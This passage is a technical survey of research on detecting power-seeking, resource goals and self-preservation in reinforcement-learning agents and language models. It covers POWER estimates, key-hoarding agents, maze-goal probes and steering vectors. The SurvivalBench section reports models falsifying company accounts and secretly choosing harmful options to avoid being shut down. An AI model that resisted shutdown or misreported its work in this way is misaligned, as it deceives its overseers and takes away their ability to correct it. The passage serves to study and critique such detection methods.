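An agent penalised for every end state it can reach needs the same count as B, so a signature also has to include how the agent uses its estimate. A single number, λ, can express this use if the agent scores each door by its current value plus λ times the POWER of the state behind it. If one door leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the other to 1/2, an agent with λ = 4 will give up to 1 unit of current value to take the door with more POWER. An agent with λ = −4 will give up the same amount to avoid that door. An agent with λ = 0 ignores POWER when choosing, although it may still compute it, just as the program in *Variational Intrinsic Control* can compute empowerment without pursuing it.

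*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the same definition of POWER as Turner and colleagues. An agent that avoided power in this sense on many different maps would need some estimate of it. The agent could avoid power without an estimate only if the maps were alike. For instance, if shutdown were always behind the middle door, the agent could just learn to take the middle door.

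A researcher can measure the sign and size of λ by finding how much reward the agent will give up for more options, or for fewer. The measurement has to cover both agents that know their goal and agents that don't, since D acts as if λ were positive until it learns its goal and zero afterward. The researcher also needs to know whose options the network represents. An assistant whose job is to keep a person's choices open would need an estimate of that person's options, and raising that estimate might make the assistant more helpful without making it more powerful.

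### A test on small grids

On a small grid, a researcher can compute POWER by drawing thousands of random reward functions, solving each one and averaging the results, and can then test directly whether a trained agent represents POWER. No published study appears to have tested this for either POWER or empowerment.

The test needs maps on which POWER varies separately from simpler things a network might track, such as the number of exits in view. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) faces a similar difficulty in looking for human chess concepts inside a chess-playing network. One of these concepts is mobility, roughly the number of moves the pieces can make. Mobility usually helps a player win, so a network could track it as part of estimating its chance of winning the current game.

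Four layouts would separate the number of exits from the number of options. In each, the agent has the floor plan and starts in a room with one or three doors. It must keep moving forward until it reaches an end room two steps away, where it can stay. One end room in each layout holds the agent's goal, so the starting room's current value is the same in all four.

| Doors in view | End rooms behind them | POWER with γ close to 1 |
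|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3/4 |

A signal for current value would be the same in all four layouts, a count of doors would differ between layouts with one door and those with three, and a signal for option value would vary with the number of end rooms. The researcher should then move the goal further away, or out of reach, to see whether the signal stays the same while current value falls.

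Since the floor plan is part of the network's input, a flexible probe might compute POWER itself rather than read it from the network's representations. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network would show whether this is happening. The researcher also has to choose which goals to average over. An agent that has only fetched things from kitchens may not value access to a cellar, so the goals from its training are a better starting point than uniform random rewards.

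Another set of maps should have dynamics that were absent from the probe's training but present in the agent's, such as one-way doors, slippery floors or teleporters. If the dynamics were also new to the agent, a failure might mean only that the agent doesn't understand them, as with the chasm in XLand, and not that it lacks an estimate of its options.

The researcher would then change the signal, using the same controls as for agent B's count. An agent with a positive λ should become more likely to take a door that now seems to lead to more end rooms, while its estimate of current value stays the same. To check whether the method recovers the right answer, the researcher could test it on agents with known positive, zero and negative values of λ, built by adding POWER to their reward.

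If an agent always knows its goal from the start, training gives it no obvious reason to represent POWER, so finding no such representation would be unsurprising. Agents that learn their goals partway through, as D does, are more promising. Before they learn the goal, their ordinary value estimate should already track the number of end rooms. If the signal still tracks that number once they know the goal, and raising it still makes them give up reward for a door with more end rooms, they have come to value open options beyond their usefulness.

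## Internal goals for resources and survival

An agent can seek power by pursuing something that usually keeps options open, such as money, fuel or tools, without estimating how many options it has. A resource goal is an internal target for something useful for other ends, meaning that the agent represents the resource and chooses actions to get more of it. A survival goal is the same kind of target, but for staying in operation.

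Agent B at the fork counts end states. An agent that counts batteries instead will often make the same choice as B if each battery lets it walk to one more room. It will stop matching B's choices in a building with a charger in every room, because spare batteries there don't let it reach any new rooms.

### Keys and chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in a maze game that contains this kind of trap. The maze holds keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by walking over it and opens a chest by walking over it while carrying a key, which uses up one key. Only opening a chest earns a reward.

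The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys earned it nothing. Langosco and colleagues do not report how many surplus keys it picked up, so we can't tell how strong the preference was. Collecting them also carried little penalty, because at the discount rate of 0.999, a 50-step detour reduces the value of later rewards by only about 5%.

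In the training levels, keys give the agent power. If the agent has one key, can find no more, and faces six chests, it can leave every chest shut or open any one of them, which makes seven outcomes. A second key raises the number to 22. With only three chests, a fourth key adds no outcomes. The table gives POWER for γ close to 1, assuming each outcome's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution.

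| Keys carried | Outcomes with 6 chests | POWER | Outcomes with 3 chests | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.88 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 22 | 0.96 | 7 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 42 | 0.98 | 8 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 57 | 0.98 | 8 | 0.89 |

If time is short, fetching a useless key can reduce the agent's power, because it may put a chest the agent could otherwise have reached too far away. Since pursuing keys increases the agent's power in one set of levels and reduces it in another, a researcher who found a signal for keys in this network would have to know the number of chests before calling it a sign of power-seeking.

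In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built their own version of the game. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and surplus-key levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent could open at most three chests in either. They varied the share of surplus-key levels in training. With standard training, the agent kept collecting more keys than it needed until that share reached about 10%. In CoinRun, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of the levels was enough to greatly improve the agent's behaviour.

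Rare exceptions may not be enough, according to a theorem in the same paper. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 5% of the training levels have surplus keys. An agent that plays perfectly elsewhere and scores 0 on those levels loses at most 0.05 on average. Training that stops within 0.05 of the best possible average may therefore produce this agent.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a training method that finds and replays the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. To calculate that score exactly, their program compared 21,600 orders in which the agent could collect keys and open chests. With the exact score, the most flexible version of the method worked at every nonzero share of surplus-key levels they tested, down to 1 in 100,000. When the program instead estimated the best score from the highest seen so far, the same version did worse than standard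 training. With only three chests, the agent rarely gets a high score by luck, so this estimate made its shortfall look smaller than it was.

In both studies the agent behaves as if it wants keys, but other explanations are possible. It may have a habit of heading for the nearest key, or it may want open chests and treat every key as useful because every key was useful in training. Extra training on levels with surplus keys doesn't show which explanation is right, since it could remove a desire for keys or correct a mistake about when keys are useful.

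Langosco and colleagues infer goals from behaviour. Their formal definition depends on whether the agent's path is more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is following an arbitrary rule for moving. They accept that a different goal might explain the same path. They also found that, in CoinRun, the part of the network that chooses actions and the part that estimates value had learned different substitutes for the coin. A probe of the value estimate could therefore find a goal that the agent's actions do not serve.

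### A goal inside a maze-solving network

Another of Langosco and colleagues' agents was a mouse rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. It gave researchers an early chance to locate a goal inside a trained network. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes towards the corner.

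Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, first asked whether they could predict which target the mouse would choose. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model with three distances as inputs was right 82.4% of the time.

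The straight-line distance from the split to the cheese helped to predict the mouse's choice even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps the mouse would have to walk. They conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it. On this account, the network has several goals, and the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

They then looked about halfway through the network, where the activations form 128 grids, or channels, of 16 × 16 numbers each. They identified by eye 11 channels that were active at the position corresponding to the cheese. They then ran the network on one maze and replaced the values in these channels with those from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the swap changed the most likely move at the split in 40% of 200 mazes. If the cheese was in the same place, the swap changed it in 11%. So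 the channels affect the mouse's choice mainly through the cheese's location, but they also carry other information that affects it.

In one test, Mini and colleagues changed just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer, setting it to 5.5 in one of the cheese channels. The mouse often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This did not work for every location, and it worked less well the further the target was from the path to the top right corner.

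They measured the effect as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to each target. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average over all targets was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself was more effective than either edit, so other parts of the network must also carry its location.

The 11 channels may reflect perception rather than a goal, since a mouse that avoided cheese would need them too. The edit is better evidence of a goal, because it made the mouse walk towards a place that held no cheese. But the mouse sometimes didn't go to the edited location, just as it sometimes doesn't go to the cheese, so something else must help determine whether it pursues the location that the channels mark.

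Steering gave similar results. Mini and colleagues computed a vector by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations while the mouse was moving made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese, often as if it couldn't see any. Adding the vector did not make it more likely to go for the cheese. Adding a corresponding vector for the top right corner drew the mouse there, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. If these vectors measured how much the network wanted each target, we would expect both adding and subtracting them to affect where the mouse went.

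The Sokoban studies of 2025 extended this kind of work from targets to plans by finding and altering a network's representation of its future moves. But neither cheese nor a solved puzzle is a resource. Reaching the cheese ends the game, so the mouse can't use it for anything else.

The same tools could test the keys-and-chests agent. A researcher would look for channels that track keys and measure how much they affect the agent's next move as it picks up more keys. If the agent collects keys only to open chests, and has learned that surplus keys are useless, the influence of these channels should drop sharply once it carries as many keys as there are chests left. Their influence should not drop this way if the agent has a resource goal.

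### Rewards for gaining power and for holding it

While a resource is useful, an agent that values it for its own sake (terminally) and one that values it as a means to other goals (instrumentally) both have reason to get it, so they are hard to tell apart. An agent can even be rewarded for power itself and behave exactly like an agent without that reward, depending on whether the reward is for gaining power or for holding it.

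Designers often add bonuses to a reward function to help an agent learn, a practice known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer uses a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

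Let Φ be POWER, so that the agent gets a bonus for moving to a state with more power and pays a penalty for moving to one with less. Suppose it passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. After discounting, its bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + ...

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket. If the agent runs forever and γ is below 1, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This amount depends only on the agent's starting state, so it cannot change which plan is best.

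We can check this at the fork with γ = 0.9. Let F be the POWER of the fork. If the agent shuts down, its first bonus is 0.9 × 1/2 − F = 0.45 − F. It then receives a penalty of 0.05 at every step for staying in a state with a POWER of 1/2, and these penalties have a discounted total of 0.45. If it goes right, its first bonus is larger, at 0.9 × 2/3 − F = 0.6 − F, but its later penalties have a discounted total of 0.6. In both cases, the bonus and penalties sum to −F.

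A researcher looking for an internal signature of power-seeking might therefore find a signal in a network that rises with every gain in power, and confirm that the signal functions as a reward. But if the network also subtracts the matching losses and plans perfectly, the signal makes no difference to the network's optimal choices in any building.

The cancellation can fail in practice. If an episode stops after T steps, the sum keeps an extra term, γᵀΦ(s_T), which favours plans that end with more power. At γ = 0.99 and T = 128, this term is 0.28 times the POWER of the final state. Designers can remove it by setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode. An agent that is still learning, or that looks only one step ahead, may also respond to the immediate bonus without accounting for the later terms that cancel it.

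*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any change to the reward function, other than adding a potential-based bonus or multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, can make the wrong policy optimal in some environment. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that are not potential-based. For example, an agent rewarded for gaining power but not penalized for losing it can collect more reward by repeatedly giving power up and taking it back.

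Keys and chests show the same difference. Suppose we reward an agent for each key it picks up and take the reward back when it uses the key. Apart from the effect of episodes ending, this reward has the potential-based form and gives the agent no reason to hoard. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the goal their agents seem to pursue as a reward for each key collected plus a reward for each chest opened. Under that goal, the agent keeps its reward for a key after using it, so it may get more reward by taking long detours for keys that will never open anything.

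A bonus for holding power does change choices. Suppose the agent maximises its long-run average reward, and its goal pays 1 per step in shutdown and 0.8 per step in the lower right corner. We add w times the POWER of its current state at every step. Shutdown is then worth 1 + w/2 and the corner is worth 0.8 + 2w/3. With no weight on power, shutdown is better. The corner becomes better when

w × (2/3 − 1/2) > 1 − 0.8

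which means that w must be greater than 1.2. At w = 1.2 both are worth 1.6, and at w = 3 the corner is worth 2.8 and shutdown 2.5. An agent with a weight of 1 would still shut down on this map.

### What several environments can reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, but in a single environment many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues explain that Amin and Singh (2016) divided this ambiguity into two parts. The first arises because doubling all of an agent's rewards leaves its best choices unchanged, so behaviour can show how much weight the agent puts on power only relative to its other rewards. The second arises because the observed situations don't distinguish between the candidate goals. Watching the agent in environments with different transitions can reduce this second part.

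*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) reports that later work, including a 2021 study by Cao and colleagues, also reduced the ambiguity by combining behaviour from several tasks. The fork shows how this can work for power.

On the original map, the agent with w = 3 makes the same choices as an agent that has no interest in power and gets 2.5 per step from shutdown and 2.8 from the lower right corner. Blocking off the upper right corner distinguishes the agent that values power from the one that values a particular room. The lower right corner then no longer offers a choice, so its POWER falls to 1/2 and it is worth only 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3 to the first agent, which switches to shutdown. The second agent still goes right.

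This method would not detect a bonus for gains in power. If the agent recalculates POWER for each building, the bonuses cancel within each one, so the agent's optimal choices can't reveal them, whichever buildings are used. An internal measurement might reveal the bonuses, but they wouldn't indicate a disposition to seek more power than the agent would seek for its other rewards alone.

Changing the layout alone doesn't separate terminal from instrumental valuing, since agent D would also respond to the bricked-up corner until it learned its goal. Giving the keys-and-chests agent more keys than it can use is the counterpart of telling D its goal. The agent must also know the extra keys are useless, or it may keep collecting them by mistake.

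### A proposed test for terminal survival

Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, proposes a way to tell whether an agent values survival for its own sake. Altman compares agents that maximise the time they stay alive with agents that maximise task reward and survive only because it helps them earn that reward. Both kinds move around a 10 × 10 grid with a goal cell and a shutdown trap. The main experiment uses 30 recorded runs of each kind, each 100 steps long.

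The record of each step holds seven quantities: the agent's two coordinates, its action, its reward, a safety signal, its closeness to the goal, and whether it is alive. Altman feeds these records into a quantum Boltzmann machine. A Boltzmann machine is a network whose visible units take in data and whose hidden units learn regularities in it. This one has seven visible and eight hidden units and runs on an ordinary computer. "Quantum" refers to the mathematics that describes the hidden units.

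Altman divides the hidden units into two halves and calculates the von Neumann entropy of one half, which measures how uncertain its state is. Altman hypothesizes that survival is tied more closely to the rest of the agent's record when it is a terminal goal, and that this produces entanglement between the halves, which raises the entropy. A record must also pass three other tests to count as evidence that the agent values survival terminally, and two filters reject repetitive movement.

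In the main experiment, the average entropy was 0.381 higher for the agents that valued survival terminally, and the full procedure classified the two kinds of agent with 100% accuracy. But the size of the gap is unstable. A rerun with nominally the same settings gave 0.577, a comparison with 100 runs per kind gave 0.241, and a test of different network sizes gave 0.038 for eight hidden units. In a test of larger grids, the gap fell from 0.863 on the 10 × 10 grid to 0.0025 on a 50 × 50 grid.

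Altman also varied how much weight an agent put on survival, in 11 steps from 0 to 1 with 20 runs at each. Average entropy rose with this weight (correlation 0.934), from 0.60 at a weight of 0 to 0.84 at a weight of 1. But the runs at each step varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.25 at a weight of 0 and 0.37 at a weight of 1. The correlation describes the averages, and it would be hard to infer an agent's weight on survival from the entropy of a single run.

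The method did worse on agents designed to confuse it. It wrongly classified 40% of high-entropy control agents as valuing survival terminally. For agents that mimicked terminal survival, the error rate ranged from 40% to 75%, depending on how closely they mimicked it. These rates all exceed the 25% limit that Altman sets for safe use.

Altman also reports that the trained machine failed to transfer to a new environment. Altman applied it, without retraining, to agents in a corridor of 50 cells, using the same seven quantities. The entropy gap was −0.035, so the agents that valued survival terminally had slightly lower entropy than the others. Altman concludes that the machine needs retraining for each environment.

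Even where the method works, it uses no information from inside the agents. The hidden units belong to Altman's Boltzmann machine, whose only input is a record of what each agent did and what happened to it. If two agents with different goals produced the same record, they would get the same entropy. Altman motivates the method by arguing that behaviour alone can't reliably separate the two kinds of agent, but any difference the machine finds must already be present in the behaviour and its results.

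That difference might be quite simple. An agent that cares only about staying alive has no reason to visit the goal cell, so its positions and rewards may differ from those of an agent that works for reward. A classifier trained directly on the seven quantities would test this, but Altman's comparisons do not include one. The comparison of gaps also uses average activations instead of entropy for the other models, so it would be fairer to calculate the same entropy for an ordinary Boltzmann machine.

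There is also a problem with the entropy itself. Altman calculates it from the Hamiltonian, an expression for the energy of the hidden units once the visible units are fixed:

H(v) = −Σ aⱼ(v)hⱼ − Γ Σ σⱼˣ

Here hⱼ is the state of hidden unit j, aⱼ(v) is the input it receives from the visible units, and Γ is the strength of the term that makes the machine quantum. Every term involves only one hidden unit, so entanglement between units would require a term that connects them, such as a product of h₁ and h₂.

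Without such a term, the combined state of the eight units is a product of eight separate states, so the two halves are independent. The entropy of one half is then the sum of the entropies of its four units. For example, two fair coins tossed separately each have an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69, even though the result of one doesn't help predict the other.

We can work out what the entropy measures instead. If hⱼ can be 1 or −1 and the inverse temperature is 1, as in Altman's settings, the entropy of one unit is

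ln(2 cosh ε) − ε tanh ε, where ε = √(aⱼ² + Γ²)

With Altman's value of Γ = 0.5, the entropy of one hidden unit is 0.58 when its input is 0, 0.32 when it is 1 and 0.08 when it is 2. The entropy is therefore high when the record gives the hidden units little input, whether positive or negative. The maximum for four units is 2.33. In the corridor, the averages for all three groups of agents were between 2.22 and 2.26, close to this maximum, as expected if the units were receiving little input.

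Under the printed formula, the gap of 0.381 is a difference in how strongly two sets of records drive four units, so it is not evidence that survival is more tightly integrated into one kind of agent. The halves could be entangled if the program that produced the results includes a connection missing from the formula. Even then, entropy would be a poor measure of entanglement, because each half would also be uncertain for reasons unrelated to the other. A better measure is the mutual information between the halves (the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole), which is exactly zero for the printed formula.

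A more direct experiment would use agents that behave alike while survival is useful. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each of ten parcels it delivers, and a small reward for switching itself off at any time. Until the last parcel is delivered, a robot that values survival for its own sake and one that values it only as a means of delivering parcels both have a reason to stay on. After that, the second robot should switch itself off to collect the small reward, while the first should stay on if it values survival more than that reward.

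A researcher could record each robot's activations during the first nine deliveries, keep only pairs of robots that had moved in the same way, and train a probe to predict which would stay on after the tenth. The probe would then have to make the same prediction in buildings that were not in its training data, and for robots that had learned other jobs.

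## Directions for power-seeking and self-preservation in language models

Researchers can prompt a language model to write about power or survival, argue for them, or invent a character who wants them, and then look for a direction in the model's activations that correlates with the resulting examples. But a model that sounds self-preserving on request may have no tendency to preserve itself, so it is hard to tell what such a direction represents.

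### How researchers make a direction

The simplest recipe comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They start with questions that have two possible answers, A and B, one of which expresses the trait. A survival question might ask whether the model agrees to be shut down. For each question they write two prompts that differ only in the answer letter at the end, run the model on both, and record the activations a at that letter in one layer. The direction v is the average difference over n questions:

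v = (1/n) Σ [a(question i, trait answer) − a(question i, other answer)]

Suppose the layer had only two activations. On one question the trait answer gives (3, 1) and the other answer gives (1, 2), a difference of (2, −1). On a second question the difference is (2, 3). The average difference is v = (2, 1). With hundreds of questions, the peculiarities of each one mostly average out, as does the difference between the letters A and B if each is the trait answer equally often.

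Researchers measure the trait in new activations h by projecting them onto the direction v, which gives (h · v)/‖v‖. For v = (2, 1) and h = (5, 0), the reading is 10/√5, or about 4.5. To steer the model, they replace h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. With α = 2, the activations become (9, 2) and the reading doubles to about 8.9.

On 50 new survival questions, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the survival answer an average probability of 0.35. Adding the vector raised this average to 0.63, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.28. Without steering, a standing instruction to favour survival raised the average to 0.52. With that instruction, adding the vector gave 0.78 and subtracting it gave 0.29. Subtracting the vector therefore removed most of the instruction's effect, which suggests that the two act on some of the same activations.

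Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, had extracted directions for power a few months earlier. They distinguished a concept, which a model can recognise, from a function, which it carries out. For the concept of power, they showed the model scenarios ranked by level of power, covering ten kinds such as military, economic and expert power, and asked it to consider how much power each involved. For the function of power-seeking, they instructed the model either to seek power or not to, and compared its activations while it responded. They found that the function directions tracked a model's inclination to seek power better than the concept directions did.

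Zou and colleagues trained small additions to two Llama 2 models to shift their activations towards or away from power-seeking and immorality, and had the models play 30 text games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter model's power score was 106.2 without the additions, 108.0 when they pushed towards these traits and 100.0 when they pushed away. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the scores were 105.4, 105.5 and 99.9. The additions lowered the scores much more than they raised them. Because the training targeted both traits together, we can't tell how much of the drop came from targeting power-seeking.

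Some later work uses persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), earlier vectors often depended on hand-written prompts or multiple-choice answers, so they transferred poorly to free writing. To make a persona vector, researchers give a language model the name of a trait and have it write questions and opposing instructions for answering them, such as to value your own survival above everything or to be indifferent to it. Another model scores how strongly each answer expresses the trait, and the researchers discard answers that didn't follow the instructions. They average the activations over all the words of each remaining answer, and the vector is the difference between the averages for the two groups.

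### Choices under threat of shutdown

*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applied persona vectors to self-preservation. It began with a case study in which a model managed the accounts of a company that made a profit for two years and then a loss for three. The researchers told the model that the board would replace it after consecutive losses, and that nobody monitored what it did to the raw data. They ran four models five times each. All 40 reports for the profitable years were accurate, but 14 of the 20 reports for the final year showed a false profit. The study did not test losses without the threat of replacement, so some of the false reports may reflect a tendency to please the board.

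Lu and colleagues' benchmark, SurvivalBench, has 1,000 cases that combine 20 fields of work, 10 roles for an AI and 5 kinds of crisis. In each case, the model must choose between a lawful option that may lead to its shutdown and a harmful one that keeps it running and will probably go undetected. In the main test, they asked 20 models for two choices, one with "superficial thoughts" to show users and one with true "inner thoughts" that nobody would know about. GPT-5-Chat made the risky choice in 0.9% of its superficial answers and 92.7% of its inner ones. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never made a risky inner choice, but it refused to answer 68% of the cases.

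For the internal measurements, they used three smaller open models and mostly asked for just one choice. They also tried adding a short text to each case. One text said that fulfilling the mission mattered most, and that a model could no longer help anyone once it was shut down. Another stressed the benefits society would lose, and the last told the model to put long-term benefits first, even if this meant sacrificing someone's interests.

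| Share of risky choices | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two choices requested: superficial | 22.1% | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| Two choices requested: inner | 25.8% | 45.9% | 14.0% |
| One choice requested | 8.2% | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| One choice, with mission text | 46.4% | 9.9% | 14.1% |
| One choice, with text on benefits to society | 14.6% | 7.4% | 10.5% |
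| One choice, with text on long-term benefits | 17.5% | 6.2% | 7.8% |

Lu and colleagues suggest that models often hide risky inner thoughts behind harmless answers, though they acknowledge that they can't establish what a model's real thoughts are. Another possible explanation is that asking for thoughts no one will ever know leads the model to write as a scheming character. Llama made the risky choice in 4.1% of cases when it gave one answer, and in 45.9% when the prompt asked for a secret answer. Even the answer meant for users was riskier when the prompt also asked for a secret one.

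The mission text had the largest effect on all three models. It presents survival as a means to completing a task, and the task as what matters most. A model that follows instructions could therefore become much more willing to protect itself without valuing survival for its own sake.

Lu and colleagues made a self-preservation vector for each model and projected the layer 20 activations, averaged over the model's response, onto it. The projection was higher for risky choices in all three models. In the single-choice format, it was higher for a risky response than for a safe one about 87% of the time for Qwen, 78% for Llama and 80% for the DeepSeek model, compared with 50% by chance.

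However, these readings come from the response, where the model is already making and often explaining its choice. A passage that defends survival would probably produce a high reading whatever led the model to write it. Lu and colleagues also took readings at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, but the increase they report is in the response. They also found higher readings with the added texts, but they checked only cases where a text had changed the model's choice from safe to risky. Since risky choices already had higher readings, this result adds little evidence about how the texts work.

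Steering gives more direct evidence. Lu and colleagues added the vector at each step as the model wrote, with these results:

| Steering strength | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 2.3% | 5.2% |
| −3 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| −2 | 3.1% | 2.5% | 6.6% |
| −1 | 5.1% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| 0 | 8.8% | 3.7% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 16.5% | 4.2% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 4.7% | 8.1% |
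| 3 | 32.5% | 4.8% | 7.9% |
| 4 | 21.5% | 7.1% | 9.0% |

The effect on Qwen was large and mostly regular. Its risky choices more than tripled at a strength of 2 and fell by about two-thirds at −2. At higher strengths the model repeated itself endlessly in many cases, over 30% at 3 and over 60% at 4, which probably explains why the rate of risky choices dropped at the top of the range.

The other two models changed much less. Without steering, the DeepSeek model made risky choices in 6.3% of cases in one experiment and 7.5% in another, so the rise from 7.5% to 9.0% with steering could be mostly noise. Lu and colleagues also report no comparison with random vectors of the same length. The evidence that a self-preservation vector controls survival choices is therefore strong for only one of the three models, and the mission text changed that model's choices more than any amount of steering did.

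### Are easily steered traits primitive drives?

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) compared steering with prompting for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, Bas and Novak built a vector from five prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, with 20 questions for each prompt. GPT-4.1 scored the model's answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the behaviour.

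Steering worked about as well as prompting for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and for misaligned behaviours such as deception (71.3 against 69.4). It was much worse than prompting at making the model imitate public figures (51.4 against 89.1), presumably because adding a vector can't supply facts about a person's life, such as Marie Curie's. Steering's largest gains over prompting were for power-seeking, hallucination and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Bas and Novak suggest that misaligned behaviours have distinct representations in the model and appear to be "primitive" drives.

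The paper's own results give several reasons to doubt this. Hallucination was also among the behaviours that gained most, at over 60 points, but it is more naturally seen as a failure than a drive. Steering also worked well for double spacing, which is a formatting choice rather than a drive. In Llama, steering worked worse than prompting for psychopathic behaviour, which should have been easy to steer if dark traits were primitive. Across the 50 behaviours, steering success had practically no correlation (−0.045) with how far apart the encouraging and discouraging examples were, though we might expect steering to work best where they were furthest apart if these traits had unusually distinct representations.

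The gain, which is the score under steering minus the score under prompting, could also make a trait look primitive when it isn't. If safety training makes a model reluctant to act power-hungry when prompted, the prompting score will be low and the gain will be large, even if the trait has no special status inside the model. Steering also reduced average coherence from about 88 to 49.3 and relevance to the question from around 80 to 44.0. Incoherent answers might well score highly for hallucination.

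Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, also list power-seeking among the most steerable behaviours, together with self-awareness and corrigibility. Corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct or change the model, is close to the opposite of power-seeking. If ease of steering indicated a primitive drive, models would have primitive drives both to gain control and to give it up. Li and Kasneci found that power-seeking vectors contain a separable part that weakens a model's refusals of harmful requests, so even an effective vector may not represent a single trait.

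Some traits may simply be easier to steer because they are easier to describe in contrasting prompts. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a steering vector's success often depends more on the dataset used to make it than on the model. Researchers could check this for power-seeking by making vectors from several independently written sets of prompts. If the trait is easy to steer with one set and hard with another, its place in a list of 50 behaviours reflects the prompts at least as much as the model.

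### Reading a trait and changing it

The direction that best reads a trait can differ from the one that best changes it, because reading requires activations that track the trait reliably, while steering requires activations that affect the model's behaviour. Suppose two activations are each 1 unit higher on average when a model favours survival, but unrelated variation has a variance of 4 in the first and 1/4 in the second. If this variation is independent between the two, the best linear probe weights each activation by its average difference divided by its variance, giving weights of 1/4 and 4. The difference of averages weights them equally. If the model's choice depends mainly on the first activation, steering with the probe's direction will hardly change that choice, even though the probe reads the trait better than the difference of averages does.

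Zou and colleagues found a case like this for utility, or how good a situation is for someone. A direction from logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, identified the better of two scenarios most accurately, but steering with it changed the model's writing little or not at all. The difference of averages did best overall. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found that, for truthfulness in three models, the best probe's direction changed answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of averages when both disturbed the model equally on unrelated text. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well.

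For traits closer to power, the evidence comes from Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. They prove that the difference of averages is the best single vector for moving the activations of non-trait answers onto those of trait answers, if we measure the remaining error by its average square. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i, and d̄ the average of these differences. Then

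average of ‖dᵢ − v‖² = average of ‖dᵢ − d̄‖² + ‖d̄ − v‖²

Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v = d̄. The theorem is about distances between activations, so experiments are needed to check whether the same vector is best for changing behaviour.

Im and Li tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat. They compared the difference of averages with the direction in which the pair differences vary most and the direction of a trained classifier. They scored multiple-choice questions by the average probability the model gave to the answer showing the trait. For open-ended questions, they made new vectors from full answers and had GPT-4 rate the responses from 1 to 10. The table gives the difference in scores between adding and subtracting each vector.

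| Trait and test | Difference of averages | Direction of most variation | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth-seeking, multiple choice | 36 points | 9 points | 20 points |
| Survival, multiple choice | 40 points | 21 points | 9 points |
| Wealth-seeking, open-ended rating | 0.44 | 0.12 | 2.52 |
| Survival, open-ended rating | 0.89 | 0.14 | 1.46 |

The difference of averages was clearly best on multiple-choice questions, as one might expect from the theorem. But when the model wrote freely, the classifier's direction had the larger effect on both traits. The best direction for changing a trait therefore depends partly on which behaviour one measures. Neither test covers an agent's actions, which are a third kind of behaviour.

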